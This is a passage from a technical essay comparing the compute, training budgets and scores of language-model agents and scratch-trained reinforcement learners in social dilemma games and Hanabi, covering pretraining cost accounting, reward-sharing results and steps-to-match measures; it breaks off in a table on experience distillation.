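Training compute is the most uncertain figure, because three hours at peak speed is an upper limit that a small network is unlikely to approach. The earlier count for Clean Up, which added up the network's passes, was 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The three to five hours in the table would allow 3.5 to 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, at least 24 times as much. With the lower figure, the language-model agent has used more compute than the reinforcement learner after about 680 decisions, which a team of five makes in 136 steps, about a third of one trial.

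The discrepancy comes from mixing two measures. The language model's figure counts the arithmetic it has to do, while the scratch-trained agent's figure counts the arithmetic its chip could have done. A consistent comparison uses one measure for both. If the experimenter prefers chip time, the language model's figure should also include its chip's unused capacity. At 40% of peak speed, for example, each decision would take 1.7 seconds of A100 time, and three hours would allow about 6,200 decisions.

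Another drawback of chip time is that it depends on how well programmers wrote the game. Extrapolating from measured speeds, Guo and colleagues estimate that 10⁹ steps of Coins would take about 150 hours with Melting Pot's code and the learning library RLlib, or 1,300 hours with Stable-Baselines3 instead of RLlib. Counting every hour at the A100's peak would raise the break-even point from 15,600 decisions to 780,000 or 6.8 million, even though the agents would have the same number of steps to learn from. Much of the extra time goes to simulating the game on ordinary processors while the A100 is idle.

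Training on simpler games takes so little compute that the language-model agent has almost no room to use less. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) report average PPO training times for *JaxMARL*, a library that runs both the games and the learning on the graphics chip: one minute for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game; ten minutes for SMAX, a combat game modelled on StarCraft; and 450 minutes for the card game Hanabi. At the A100's peak speed, one minute provides enough compute for 87 decisions by the 27-billion-parameter model, so two language-model agents would use as much compute in 44 steps as Overcooked's entire training run. Hanabi's training compute would cover about 39,000 decisions.

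Rutherford and colleagues also trained 1,024 separate agents at once on a task in which simple particles move around a flat world. This took 198.4 seconds, or about a fifth of a second per agent. Even if the A100 had run at peak speed throughout, training one agent would have taken less than a third of the computation the language model uses for a single decision.

Choosing an agent's settings can multiply the compute spent on training. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange, a method in which agents pass part of each reward to one another. Clean Up teams did best when each agent valued another agent's reward half as much as its own, with an average return of 1,780, against 970 when all the agents shared every reward equally. The researchers compared five degrees of sharing, so a fair value of $A$ for the best agent includes at least five training runs, and the break-even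 point rises fivefold.

### Who pays for pretraining?

Including pretraining compute can overturn all of these results. For Gemma 3 27B, $P$ is about 670,000 times the upper limit for a Coins training run. An experimenter can count all of it toward the language-model agent's total, count a share, or exclude it because it has already been used. There is a good argument for each choice.

Counting all of the language-model agent's pretraining compute makes most sense when the claim is about how much computation it takes to produce a competent player from nothing. The agent owes most of its head start to pretraining, and a laboratory without access to somebody else's model would have to do that pretraining first. There is then no break-even point, because the language-model agent has already used 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than the reinforcement learner before its first decision, and the gap grows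 with each decision.

Counting all pretraining compute against the language model therefore decides the comparison on a single game before anyone runs the experiment. The comparison is more informative across many games, because the scratch-trained agent needs a new training run for each one. If each run uses as much compute as the Coins limit, about 670,000 runs would use as much as the language model's pretraining, assuming its inference compute is small enough to ignore. Few people would want that many different games, but a general-purpose model also writes code and answers questions, and the game's results don't measure that work.

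It is also hard to say what a full charge for pretraining should include. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the predictions of another model. The $6ND$ estimate leaves out the computation used to train that other model and run it over the text. It also leaves out any experiments that Gemma 3's developers abandoned, and there were presumably some. The scratch-trained agent also relies on uncounted computation, such as that used in the years of research that produced PPO and its usual settings, though this probably amounts to far fewer FLOP.

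Charging a share treats the model like any other expensive equipment that many people use. Nobody adds the price of a whole telescope to the cost of one night's observing. The difficulty is to define a "use", since one user may ask a single question and another may run an agent for a month. Dividing the pretraining cost by tokens avoids this. Suppose the model processes $L$ tokens over its lifetime, of which one experiment accounts for $n$. The experiment's share of pretraining is $6NDn/L$, and its own inference costs $2Nn$, so the ratio between the two is

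$$\frac{6NDn/L}{2Nn} = \frac{3D}{L}.$$

The size of the model cancels out. With $D$ at 14 trillion tokens, a lifetime of 42 trillion tokens would double the compute counted for each decision and halve the break-even point in the Coins example to 7,800. A lifetime ten times as long would add 10% and lower the break-even point to about 14,200.

This is the most reasonable rule if somebody knows $L$, but usually nobody does. When weights are public, anyone can run the model privately, so even its developer can't count all the tokens. The lifetime total also depends on future use, so an experiment's share can change later if other people use the model more or less than expected. Two models with the same ability and the same training compute would be charged differently if one were more popular. An experimenter can still calculate the charge for several values of $L$ and report whether the conclusion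 changes.

Treating the cost of pretraining as already spent makes sense for a team choosing an agent today, because its choice can't recover that cost and only future spending differs between the options. This argument holds well enough for one research group, but it weakens when a decision affects whether anyone trains the next model, because large numbers of users together create the demand that pays for it.

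If a comparison excludes the language model's 14 trillion tokens of pretraining because that training is already done, it has to treat the scratch-trained agent the same way. Once someone has trained a good Clean Up network and published its weights, that training is also done, and the network uses less compute than the language model from the first decision.

In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) make the related argument that researchers shouldn't train every agent from scratch when they could reuse earlier policies or data. Large projects already reuse earlier work after changing an agent's design, since retraining would cost too much, but their methods are often improvised.

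In one set of Atari experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used an agent trained for 400 million frames to teach a new agent, which had 10 million frames to learn in. Their method had the new agent imitate the teacher at first, then put less weight on imitation as the agent improved, and the new agent ended up outperforming the teacher. Its sample budget was either 10 million frames or 410 million, depending on whether the teacher's experience counts. Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing methods that start from the same earlier computation. Two agents trained from scratch can meet that condition, as can two harnesses around one language model, but a language model and a randomly initialised network can't.

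### Why the pretraining figure keeps changing

Even a full charge doesn't give a permanent figure, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed to match Gemma 3 27B would fall from 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 6 × 10²² in two years. This would still be about 19,000 times the Coins limit, so the verdict under full charging would not change, but a verdict that depended on a share of $P$ might.

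The public knows only rough limits on the training compute of the strongest commercial models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on disclosures by the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far below it. That limit is 44 times the estimate for Gemma. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

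A limit on most models isn't an estimate for any particular one, and Claude Opus 5.5, which played best in OpenSocialJax, could be an exception. Anthropic hasn't published the model's parameter count, so nobody outside the company can calculate $c$. Experimenters can use prices instead. A price presumably recovers some of the pretraining cost, but it also reflects profit, discounts and idle hardware.

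The formula $6ND$ can also miss a large part of the training. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and scientific problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, doesn't depend on this stage. IT之家's account of his comparison shows how much the stage can matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss (about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

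Counting only these models' pretraining tokens would leave out much of the computation that separates o3 from GPT-4o. The omitted stage, reinforcement learning, uses computation both to generate the model's attempts and to train the model on them. The limit of 10²⁶ does seem to include this stage. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from McCandlish to that effect.

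This stage also complicates the contrast between the two kinds of agent, because a modern language model has learned partly by trial and error, like an agent trained from scratch, though usually on different tasks.

### Exchanging training for computation during play

The calculation so far counts the computation used for training and for playing separately. An agent's designer can often trade one for the other, by training a better player or by giving a weaker one more computation per move. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board.

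Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. Before each move, a neural network guides a search through possible continuations. In training, each search examined 64 positions, or nodes. Jones varied the size and depth of the networks and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. He then played the snapshots against one another to calculate Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger will win. On the 9-by-9 board, he also had some of the snapshots play again with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

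At a given strength, ten times as much training compute let the agent use about fifteen times less compute during play, until the search was down to a single node. The compute needed per move is therefore proportional to $A^{-1.18}$, where $A$ is training compute, because $10^{1.18}$ is about 15. Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute during play than in training. He explained the result by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions it might meet.

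This rate also shows how to divide a budget. If an agent will make $T$ decisions, its total cost is $A + Tc$, with $c$ proportional to $A^{-1.18}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest way to reach a given strength:

$$A = 1.18\,Tc.$$

The designer should therefore use slightly more compute for training than for all the moves the agent will ever make. An agent that will play millions of games should train for longer and search less on each move than one built for a single tournament.

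The scratch-trained agents in social dilemmas are far from that balance. An IPPO agent makes one pass through its network per decision and doesn't search, so it is already at Jones's floor and can't reduce its playing compute any further. With the figures assumed earlier for Clean Up, it would have to make about 15 billion decisions before playing used as much compute as training. Adding search would be harder than in Hex, because the agent sees only part of the map and would have to predict six other players who act at the same time.

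The two sides also use very different amounts of computation. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fitted a new type of curve to Jones's data, estimates that one search node takes about 4.1 million FLOP for one of his networks, so a 64-node search takes about 2.6 × 10⁸ FLOP. The 27-billion-parameter model uses about 800,000 times as much as that search to read one prompt.

Later work on board games supports the general pattern but not necessarily the exact rate. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the agents' ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute, much as in Hex, and their strength also depended predictably on network size.

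Neumann and Gros also found that a fixed amount of training compute produces a stronger agent when it is used to train a larger network and training stops long before performance levels off. If the same law held for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger in the same training time by using networks up to a hundred times larger, though Neumann and Gros caution that those games differ from the ones they studied. A larger network needs more compute per move, however, so a smaller one may still be preferable when there is a time limit.

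Their result creates a conflict between matching agents by environment steps and matching them by FLOP. Fixing the number of steps encourages large networks, because extra computation per step doesn't count against the budget. Under a fixed FLOP budget, each step of a large network uses more of the budget, so the best agent may train for fewer steps. A single training run chosen for one kind of budget may not represent scratch-trained agents well under the other.

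For language models, the closest equivalent to a larger search is more reasoning, or several attempts from which the model or a separate checker picks the best. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) compared this with pretraining a larger model, on mathematics problems at equal total FLOP. Extra inference compute could let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model already solved some of the time. Pretraining the larger model was the better use of compute on the hardest problems, or when the model had to answer a very large number of questions relative to its pretraining tokens. The experiments did not produce a single exchange rate like Jones's.

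Nobody has measured such a rate for language-model agents in Clean Up or Commons Harvest. OpenSocialJax doesn't supply one because Guo and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting: medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, low for GLM-5.3-Flash and off for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its ranking therefore reflects both the models and their reasoning settings. To separate the two, an experimenter could run each model at several reasoning limits and plot return against FLOP per decision, or against price where the parameter count is secret.

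## How far does the reinforcement learner's training decide the winner?

A scratch-trained agent's score depends on how long it trained and which reward it trained on, at least as much as a language model's score depends on its reasoning setting. Experimenters choose the training length and the reward, and the same algorithm can score poorly under one choice and almost perfectly under another. The clearest example is the card game Hanabi, where two groups trained MAPPO on very different sample budgets.

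### MAPPO's two results in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out every card of one colour or rank in somebody else's hand. Each correctly placed card earns the team a point, up to 25, and three wrong plays end the game. Since the players share one score, their individual and collective interests don't conflict. Hanabi is useful as evidence because both kinds of agent have played it under documented budgets.

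Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on records of 160 games and tested it with two prompts. The Sherlock prompt gives advice on strategy and includes a list, generated by the game software, of the colours and ranks each card could still have. With the Mycroft prompt, the model has to work out those possibilities itself and carry its conclusions from turn to turn as notes. Averaged over teams of two to five, the trained model scored 12.3 with Sherlock and 8.3 with Mycroft.

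Ramesh and colleagues trained a separate MAPPO agent for each of four team sizes, using 64,000 games per agent. They report the average score in successive blocks of 6,400 games. Averaged over the four team sizes, the score was 6.39 in the best block and 5.61 in the last. The four agents played 256,000 games in total. The language model learned from about 1,600 times fewer games and still scored higher.

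In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) trained MAPPO for up to 10 billion environment steps. They compared it with IPPO and with published results for SAD, which had done well in Hanabi, and VDN, which sums the agents' separate value estimates.

| Agent | Training per team size | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players | Average |
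|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (Ramesh and colleagues), last block | 64,000 games | 7.88 | 3.89 | 5.49 | 5.16 | 5.61 |
| MAPPO (Ramesh and colleagues), best block for each team size | 64,000 games | 7.88 | 8.79 | 6.74 | 6.19 | 7.40 |
| MAPPO (Yu and colleagues) | Up to 10¹⁰ steps | 23.89 | 23.77 | 23.57 | 23.04 | 23.57 |
| IPPO (Yu and colleagues) | Up to 10¹⁰ steps | 24.00 | 23.25 | 22.52 | 20.75 | 22.63 |
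| SAD | Up to 10¹⁰ steps | 23.87 | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 | 23.22 |
| VDN | Up to 10¹⁰ steps | 23.83 | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.28 | 22.96 |

With the larger budget, MAPPO matches or beats SAD at every team size and scores about 11 points more than the language model did with its better prompt. With the smaller budget, it scores below the language model under both prompts.

Comparing the budgets requires converting games into steps. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* that a game of Hanabi lasts at most 89 turns. If each turn counts as a step, 64,000 games are at most 5.7 million steps, or 0.057% of the 10 billion that Yu and colleagues give as a maximum. In a public set of human games, two-player games average 65 turns and three-player games 58, so a better estimate is 4 million steps, or 0.04%. Some of Yu and colleagues' runs may have stopped before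 10 billion steps, but even a run of 1 billion would have been more than a hundred times as long as the runs of Ramesh and colleagues.

The smaller budget also allows far fewer rounds of updates. Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 games in parallel and collected 100 steps from each between rounds. At 100,000 steps a round, 64,000 games would allow at most 57 rounds, while 10 billion steps would allow 100,000. Smaller batches would allow more rounds, but in their tests on StarCraft and football, MAPPO ended up playing badly when batches were too small. The scores from the short runs suggest that training was unfinished. The two-player agent's score rose to 7.37 in its third block, fell to 3.05 in its fifth and finished at 7.88.

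Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learners for Hanabi generally need tens of millions of games. Their comparison supports a conclusion about how much an agent can learn from a small amount of data, but not the broader conclusion that the language model is the better Hanabi player. A full training run is also short enough to be practical, since JaxMARL needs 450 minutes for Hanabi.

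The scoring rules may also have favoured the language model. Under the usual rule, a team that loses all three lives through wrong plays scores zero. Ramesh and colleagues let language-model teams keep their points after running out of lives. Their MAPPO scores seem to follow the stricter rule, because the four-player agent averaged 0.00 over its first 6,400 games. Even random play places some cards correctly, so an average that low is hard to explain unless lost games counted as zero. Grooten and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simplified Hanabi, where their agents were soon placing about five cards a game but still scored zero because they kept losing all their lives.

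### What the 160 games leave out

Qwen, the small language model, was trained on the 160 games played by teams of o3, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. o3 also rated the available moves in each position from −1 to 1. In training, Qwen wrote 16 replies to each recorded position and received a reward based on o3's rating of the move it had picked.

Qwen gets much more information than MAPPO does from the same number of turns, because o3, which already plays far better than Qwen, rates each of its options. MAPPO gets a point when a card is played successfully and has to discover which earlier hint made that possible. The ratio of 1,600 compares only the number of games, and excludes o3's training, the computation o3 used to play them, and its ratings. If a strong Hanabi program had rated MAPPO's moves in the same way, MAPPO would probably have needed fewer games too.

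The ratio also leaves out how much computation each side used. The o3 data contained about 6,000 positions, so Qwen wrote about 96,000 replies if it saw each position once. If each reply took about 4,800 tokens, as with the finished model and the Sherlock prompt, writing them took roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, excluding updates to the weights. MAPPO's networks are much smaller. With the settings that Yu and colleagues used, and assuming two million FLOP for each pass through a network, all 256,000 games would take around 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, excluding the simulation of the game. On these estimates, the language model used about a thousand times more computation than MAPPO, although it learned from 1,600 times fewer games.

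The untrained Qwen is a better example of an agent with no experience of the game beyond its pretraining. Training raised its score by 7.5 points with Sherlock and 6.6 with Mycroft, so it started at about 4.8 and 1.7. MAPPO scored 5.61 in its last block, so 64,000 games were enough for it to overtake the untrained Qwen but not the trained one. It also remained behind the best untrained models in the study, which included o3 and Grok-3-mini and averaged around 15 to 18. A full MAPPO run beats all of these, though stronger language models have come out since.

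### Budgets also reorder scratch-trained methods

A short training budget favours some reinforcement learners over others, so it affects which of them the language model is compared with. *CoDreamer*, the study that gave IPPO only 500,000 steps in four Melting Pot games, tested methods designed for small budgets. Its agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and then practise on the model's predictions instead of in the game. In one version, IDreamer, each agent has its own world model, which doesn't communicate with the others. In the full version, nearby agents exchange information both when predicting and when choosing actions.

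Every agent received the group's total reward, so these games tested cooperation without a social dilemma. With the scores of all runs scaled to between 0 and 1, IPPO never got above 0.1. *CoDreamer* reports that its full method came close to 1.0 in a quarter of runs and that IDreamer scored between the two. The world models have more than 16 million parameters, so the amount of computation differed greatly even though the step counts were equal.

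The experiment stops at 500,000 steps, so it can't show whether IPPO would have caught up. In the same study's simpler physics tasks, where agents receive short lists of numbers rather than images, IPPO led at first, but IDreamer passed it after about 100,000 steps. The full method started more slowly than either but finished highest, by a fairly small margin.

Grooten and colleagues found a similar reversal over a much longer run. They simplified Hanabi by letting players see their own cards, and compared PPO with vanilla policy gradient, an older method that doesn't limit how far each update can move the policy. PPO was the first to score above zero but then levelled off. After roughly 2.5 billion steps, it averaged 20.66, while the older method averaged 23.72. An experimenter who stopped early would have chosen PPO as the stronger opponent for a language model.

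Extra training steps sometimes close the gap between two methods. Yu and colleagues report that on one difficult StarCraft map, MAPPO won 52% of games and a rival method, RODE, won 90% when both had the same number of steps. When MAPPO trained for up to 10 million steps, it won 91%.

### The reward can matter more than the budget

In Hanabi, more training made MAPPO much better at the task its designers had set it. In Clean Up, more training may not help at all if each agent's reward counts only its own apples. The evidence is in Guo and colleagues' reward-exchange experiments, where agent $i$ learns from

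$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward, $n$ is the number of agents and $s$ is the share that it keeps. How much it values another agent's apple relative to its own is the ratio $\frac{1-s}{(n-1)s}$. A ratio of 0 is purely individual reward, and a ratio of 1 weights everyone equally. With seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means $s = 1/4$, so each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and passes an eighth to each of the other six.

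| Value of another agent's reward relative to one's own | Return in Clean Up | Return in Commons Harvest (open) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 ± 87 | 70 ± 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 ± 340 | 283 ± 42 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 ± 410 | 393 ± 21 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 ± 90 | 420 ± 35 |

The ranges are standard deviations. In Clean Up, the gap between ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 is about as large as the variation between runs, so the best ratio is uncertain, but individual reward clearly differs from all the others. Guo and colleagues suggest that fully common reward does worse than partial exchange because agents can't easily tell which of their own actions helped, and can do nothing and still benefit from others' work. In Commons Harvest, however, common reward did best, so no single degree of sharing is best for both games.

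Too few training steps are unlikely to explain the zero in Clean Up. Cleaning earns an agent no direct reward, and apples grow only when at least three agents clean, so one agent that starts cleaning by chance will usually see no benefit. Leibo and colleagues' individual-reward agents were still not significantly better than random after 10⁹ steps in Melting Pot.

A second change to the reward, social value orientation, divided the results just as sharply. It penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the other agents' average reward departs from a target angle, which runs from 0° for a selfish agent to 90° for an altruistic one. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues report returns below 0.1 at 0° and 22.5°, about 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°.

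The individual-reward agent is the closest match for a language model told to maximise its own score, because its stated goal is the same. But a team of language models would beat it by collecting a single apple. That win would show that the models had escaped a trap in which selfish learners stay stuck. It would be weak evidence of how well they play, because the same algorithm can reach 1,780.

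The match is still imperfect, because telling a language model to maximise its own score doesn't change its weights as a reward would during training. The model keeps whatever cooperative habits it acquired in training, and its prompt may explain why cleaning is worthwhile. The individual-reward agent has neither. If a language-model team does better, the cause could be foresight, a cooperative disposition or the explanation in the prompt.

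The agent trained at a ratio of 0.5 is the better comparison for a claim about how well each kind of agent can manage the river and the orchard. The language models should then be told to value the others' apples half as much as their own, or to maximise the team's total. Guo and colleagues found that ratio by trying five, so the experimenter should also be allowed to try five instructions for the language models. In both cases, the score should be the number of apples collected, not the altered reward that the agents learned from.

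When a language model is told to act in its own interest and a network is trained to act in the group's interest, comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the type of agent. If the network wins, it may be only because of the goal its designers gave it.

### Partners from outside the training run

The MAPPO and IPPO scores in Hanabi come from self-play. Agents that train together can develop private conventions that other players won't understand, such as using a hint about red to mean "discard your oldest card". Long training in self-play can therefore produce a team that plays very well together but whose members play poorly with anyone else.

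Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, test agents with stand-ins for human players. They trained networks to imitate moves from about 101,000 two-player and 46,500 three-player games on a Hanabi website. These imitators were fragile, scoring zero in about 70% of three-player games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved the networks with IPPO, adding a penalty for moving away from the imitated play. The finished stand-ins score about 21 to 23 with copies of themselves, and they predict players' moves in unseen human games nearly as well as the pure imitators.

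The stand-ins stay hidden behind an online interface, so nobody can train against them. Entrants get 3,079 human games to learn from. The average scores with the stand-ins include these:

| Agent | How it prepared | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | Self-play designed to prevent private conventions | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | Training alongside a network that copies the public human games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
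| IPPO with an imitation penalty | Imitation of the public human games, then self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| IPPO | Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions in the prompt | No Hanabi training | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No Hanabi training | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation only | The public human games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

In tests by Yu and colleagues, IPPO agents playing with copies of themselves scored 24.00 in two-player Hanabi and 23.25 in three-player Hanabi. A different IPPO agent scored 10.16 and 6.34 when it played with the stand-ins. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model released in 2025, had no training in Hanabi, but it roughly equals this second agent in two-player games and scores more than twice as much in three-player games. Changing the partners therefore removes the scratch-trained agent's lead, just as cutting its training budget did.

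More self-play would help little, because it would mostly refine conventions that the stand-ins don't share. Off-belief learning does help. It teaches an agent to take its partner's moves at face value instead of reading them as a private code, and it scores 21.04 in two-player games without human data. The weakness therefore comes from ordinary self-play, not from training from scratch in general. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player agent trained this way, so the language model ranked first in three-player games without being compared with its strongest rival. Its lead over the next agent was also only 0.6 points, which is too small to mean much when the language model played 100 games and the others 1,000.

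DeepSeek-R1's average scores don't show how often it failed. Its median score in two-player games was 0 with either prompt, so at least half of those games ended in three wrong plays, which the challenge scores as zero. Its median in three-player games was 18. Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after three wrong plays, so the 14.2 they report for two copies of DeepSeek-R1 isn't comparable with the 5.43 here.

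Human games are another sample budget in this challenge. When Dizdarević and colleagues built the best-response agent from the full set of human games instead of the public part, its score rose from 19.41 to 22.59 in two-player games and from 11.89 to 18.80 in three-player games. Giving DeepSeek-R1 a text description of the conventions that human players use added 4.5 points in two-player games but only 0.2 in three-player games. DeepSeek-R1's pretraining data may also have described these conventions, which would give it some of the human experience that the other agents had to get from the dataset.

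Language models seem to lose less when they play with different language models. In the Mycroft setting, teams made up entirely of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Ramesh and colleagues found that mixed teams with one Grok-3-mini scored between the two. Agents with incompatible private conventions would have scored below both. The result covers only one pair of models, and both probably learned from much of the same text, which could have given them common conventions without joint training.

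### Steps to match

One way to avoid choosing a single budget is to report how much training the scratch-trained agent needs to catch up. Let $S$ be the language-model agent's score, and let $L(n)$ be the scratch-trained agent's average score after $n$ environment steps, measured with the same rules and partners. The steps to match are

$$n^* = \min\{\,n : L(m) \ge S \text{ for every measured } m \ge n\,\}.$$

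When training is unstable, the condition on later measurements keeps a temporary rise in score from counting as catching up. The two-player MAPPO agent in the short Hanabi runs, for example, passed a score of 7 in its third block, dropped below it in the fourth and was above it again at the end.

The published Hanabi results allow rough estimates of how much training MAPPO needs to match Qwen, if we ignore the difference in scoring rules. The untrained Qwen scores 4.8 with the Sherlock prompt. The average of the short MAPPO runs first passes that score in the second block, which ends after 12,800 games, or about 0.8 million steps per team size. It then drops below 4.8 in several later blocks and stays above it for good only in the last one, if at all. To match the trained Qwen's 12.3, MAPPO needs somewhere between the 4 million steps of the short runs and the 10 billion of the long ones.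 That range covers a factor of about 2,500, and only a full learning curve could narrow it. MAPPO also needs a new network for each team size, so the total for all four sizes is the sum of four training runs.

A similar measure exists for ordinary language modelling. Danny Hernandez and colleagues introduced "effective data transferred" in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, published in 2021. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code and asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from random weights. If the fine-tuned model used $D_F$ of code and the other would need $D_E$, the data transferred is $D_T = D_E - D_F$. They found that it followed

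$$D_T \approx k\,D_F^{0.18}\,N^{0.38},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is a constant, as long as code was scarce. Larger models therefore gained more from the same pretraining. When code was plentiful, pretraining could leave a small model worse off than starting from scratch.

Steps to match correspond to $D_E$. They also equal $D_T$ if the language-model agent had no training in the game. If it did train in the game, $D_T$ is the steps to match minus the agent's own training steps. For the trained Qwen, which learned from 40 games per team size, $D_T$ is more than 63,960 games.

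Hernandez and colleagues, however, compared two models with the same architecture, so only pretraining differed. In a game, the two agents also differ in network size, in the form of their observations, in what the prompt explains and sometimes in how they learn. Steps to match measure the combined value of all these advantages, not just pretraining. To isolate pretraining's share, an experimenter would have to train a language model in the game from random weights, which would be very expensive.

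The number of steps to match is undefined when the scratch-trained agent can never reach the language model's score. This appears to be true of individual-reward IPPO in Clean Up against any language-model team that keeps apples growing. At a ratio of 0.5, the same algorithm could match a team return of 1,000 well within a normal training run. The number of steps to match therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which reward the learner trained on.

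If an agent hasn't caught up by the end of its run, the experimenter should report a lower limit on the training needed, not a failure to match. The short MAPPO runs, for example, show only that matching 12.3 takes more than 64,000 games. The claim that no amount of training would be enough needs support from a learning curve that has levelled off, or from an argument like the one about lone cleaners.

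With unfamiliar partners, there may also be no number of training steps at which the reinforcement learner matches the language model, because its learning curve may level off or fall first. Further self-play can raise IPPO's score with its own copies while making its conventions less like those of other players. In three-player Hanabi with the human stand-ins, ordinary IPPO may never reach DeepSeek-R1's score of 14.62, even though it scores above 23 in self-play.

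## Can both kinds of agent be given the same experience to learn from?

The steps-to-match measure compares a learner's progress with a fixed score. In an equal-experience design, both agents instead learn from the same number of environment steps. The experimenter pauses learning at set points, scores each agent in games it can't learn from, and plots the two learning curves on the same axes.

Comparisons of language models with reinforcement learners rarely work this way. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, scores both under one protocol, but only the reinforcement learner trains on the tasks. Its main PPO baseline trains for 2 million steps on each of 148 combinations of task and difficulty, or 296 million in total.

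Which agent learns better can depend on how the experimenter summarises the learning curves. In *Learn2Play Bench*, where agents replay games with hidden rules for five or ten episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0), but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between the early and late episodes (by 25.2 points, against 23.0). Measuring improvement favours an agent that starts low, so a scratch-trained agent could improve the most and still play worse at every checkpoint. Averaging over the whole curve favours an agent with a head start. The full curves are therefore more informative than either number.

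An experience budget large enough for a scratch-trained agent to learn much is too large to fit in a language model's prompt. In one set of text-adventure games described below, records used about 137 tokens per turn. At that rate, the 3 × 10⁸ steps of a SocialJax run would take 41 billion tokens.

### How a language model can use the steps

The simplest way to give a language-model agent this experience is to put records of earlier play in its prompt, as the agents in OpenSocialJax do between trials. The form of those records affects how well the agent plays. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 when the harness discarded each episode, 40.4 when the model wrote short lessons after each one, and 48.0 when the harness kept complete histories. A lesson can be wrong, and discarding the history also discards the evidence against it. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one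 agent saw a combination fail and wrote a rule that ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. Claude Opus 5, however, averaged nearly the same with lessons (48.8) as with complete histories (48.2).

Reinforcement learning can also change the language model's weights, as it did for Qwen in Hanabi. The algorithms are much the same as those used to train a small network. To save memory, researchers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

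A third method combines the other two. The model first learns from records in its prompt, and is then trained further to act the same way without those records. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls this experience distillation.

### Learning from a few dozen attempts

In their experiments, a language model attempts the same task several times, with its earlier attempts in the prompt. The researchers then make two copies of the model. The teacher sees the full record $\tau$ of those attempts, and the student doesn't. At each recorded point, the teacher chooses an action $a'$, and the student trains to make the same choice from the current attempt's history $h_t$ alone. The student minimises

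$$-\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid h_t,\, \tau)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid h_t)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The teacher's actions are never carried out, so this stage needs no further environment steps.

Gou and colleagues tested the method on 749 software-repair tasks and six text-adventure games. They compared it with PPO on the software tasks and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on the games. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts, so it doesn't need a value estimate.

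| Method | Software tasks solved on one try | Average score in text games |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
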